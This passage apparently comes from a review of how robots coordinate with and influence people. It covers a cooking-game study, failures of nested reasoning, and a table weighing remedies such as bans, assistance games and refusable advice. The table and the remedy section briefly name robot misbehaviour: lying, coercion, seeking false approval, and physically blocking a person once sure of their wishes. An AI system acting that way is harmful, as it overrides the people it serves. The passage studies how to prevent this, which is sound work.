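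The results fall short of mutual adaptation in the everyday sense. With simulated partners who could cook everything, the robot committed to a recipe first in about 80% of games, and the partner took up the robot's recipe in 84% of the games the robot led. This works well when any recipe will do. But the reward treated all three recipes as equally good, so the robot had no reason to find out whether the person wanted a different dish. The researchers list private human preferences as future work. When partners could cook only some of the recipes, the robot did learn to hold up one ingredient and watch the partner's reaction before choosing.

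Two agents at the same level can also fail to coordinate. A level-2 robot does well by leading if the human is at level 1 and waits, but if the human also reasons at level 2, both may try to lead. Two level-3 agents can have the same problem. More levels improve the prediction of how the human will react, but the robot still uses that prediction to choose whatever actions earn it the most reward.

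### How to choose a remedy

The choice depends on which failure would do the most damage. For a car that meets strangers at crossings, predictable behaviour and a few firm bans may be enough, since nobody needs to share a plan. A robot that helps someone at home often won't know what that person wants, so an assistance game or refusable advice is a better starting point. Many of the remedies also combine well. For example, designers can ban physical obstruction in an assistance game, so that the robot can't block the door however sure it becomes of what the person wants.

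| Remedy | Objection it meets | What it leaves open | Data needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, bans and limits on influence | Blocking, lying and other means the designers can describe | Means nobody described; useful influence may be lost | No new recordings, but somebody has to judge each means | Little extra |
| Staying close to human behaviour | Tactics and conventions that people would find alien | Tricks that people use; high stakes outweigh the limit | Recordings of people in the robot's position | A cloned policy inside the search or training |
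| Learned social norms | Unpredictable or aggressive behaviour | Unfair norms; means that no norm measures | Thousands of human interactions in the crossing study | An extra network to predict outcomes |
| Advice the person can refuse | Coercion | Misleading advice; reasons missing from the reward | The user's habits and willingness to accept, known or estimated during use | A separate plan for each kind of user |
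| Assistance game | Pursuing the wrong goal; seeking false approval | Indifference to means once the robot is confident; changing tastes | A human model and a realistic range of goals | Heavy, because the robot plans with a hidden goal |
| Empowerment | Taking away the person's options | Bystanders; options that nobody wants | Human behaviour, but no information about goals | Approximate estimates in all but small tasks |
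| Nested reasoning | Treating the person as someone who doesn't adapt | The robot still steers; people may reason in other ways | No recordings, but hand-written starting policies | A new round of training for each level |
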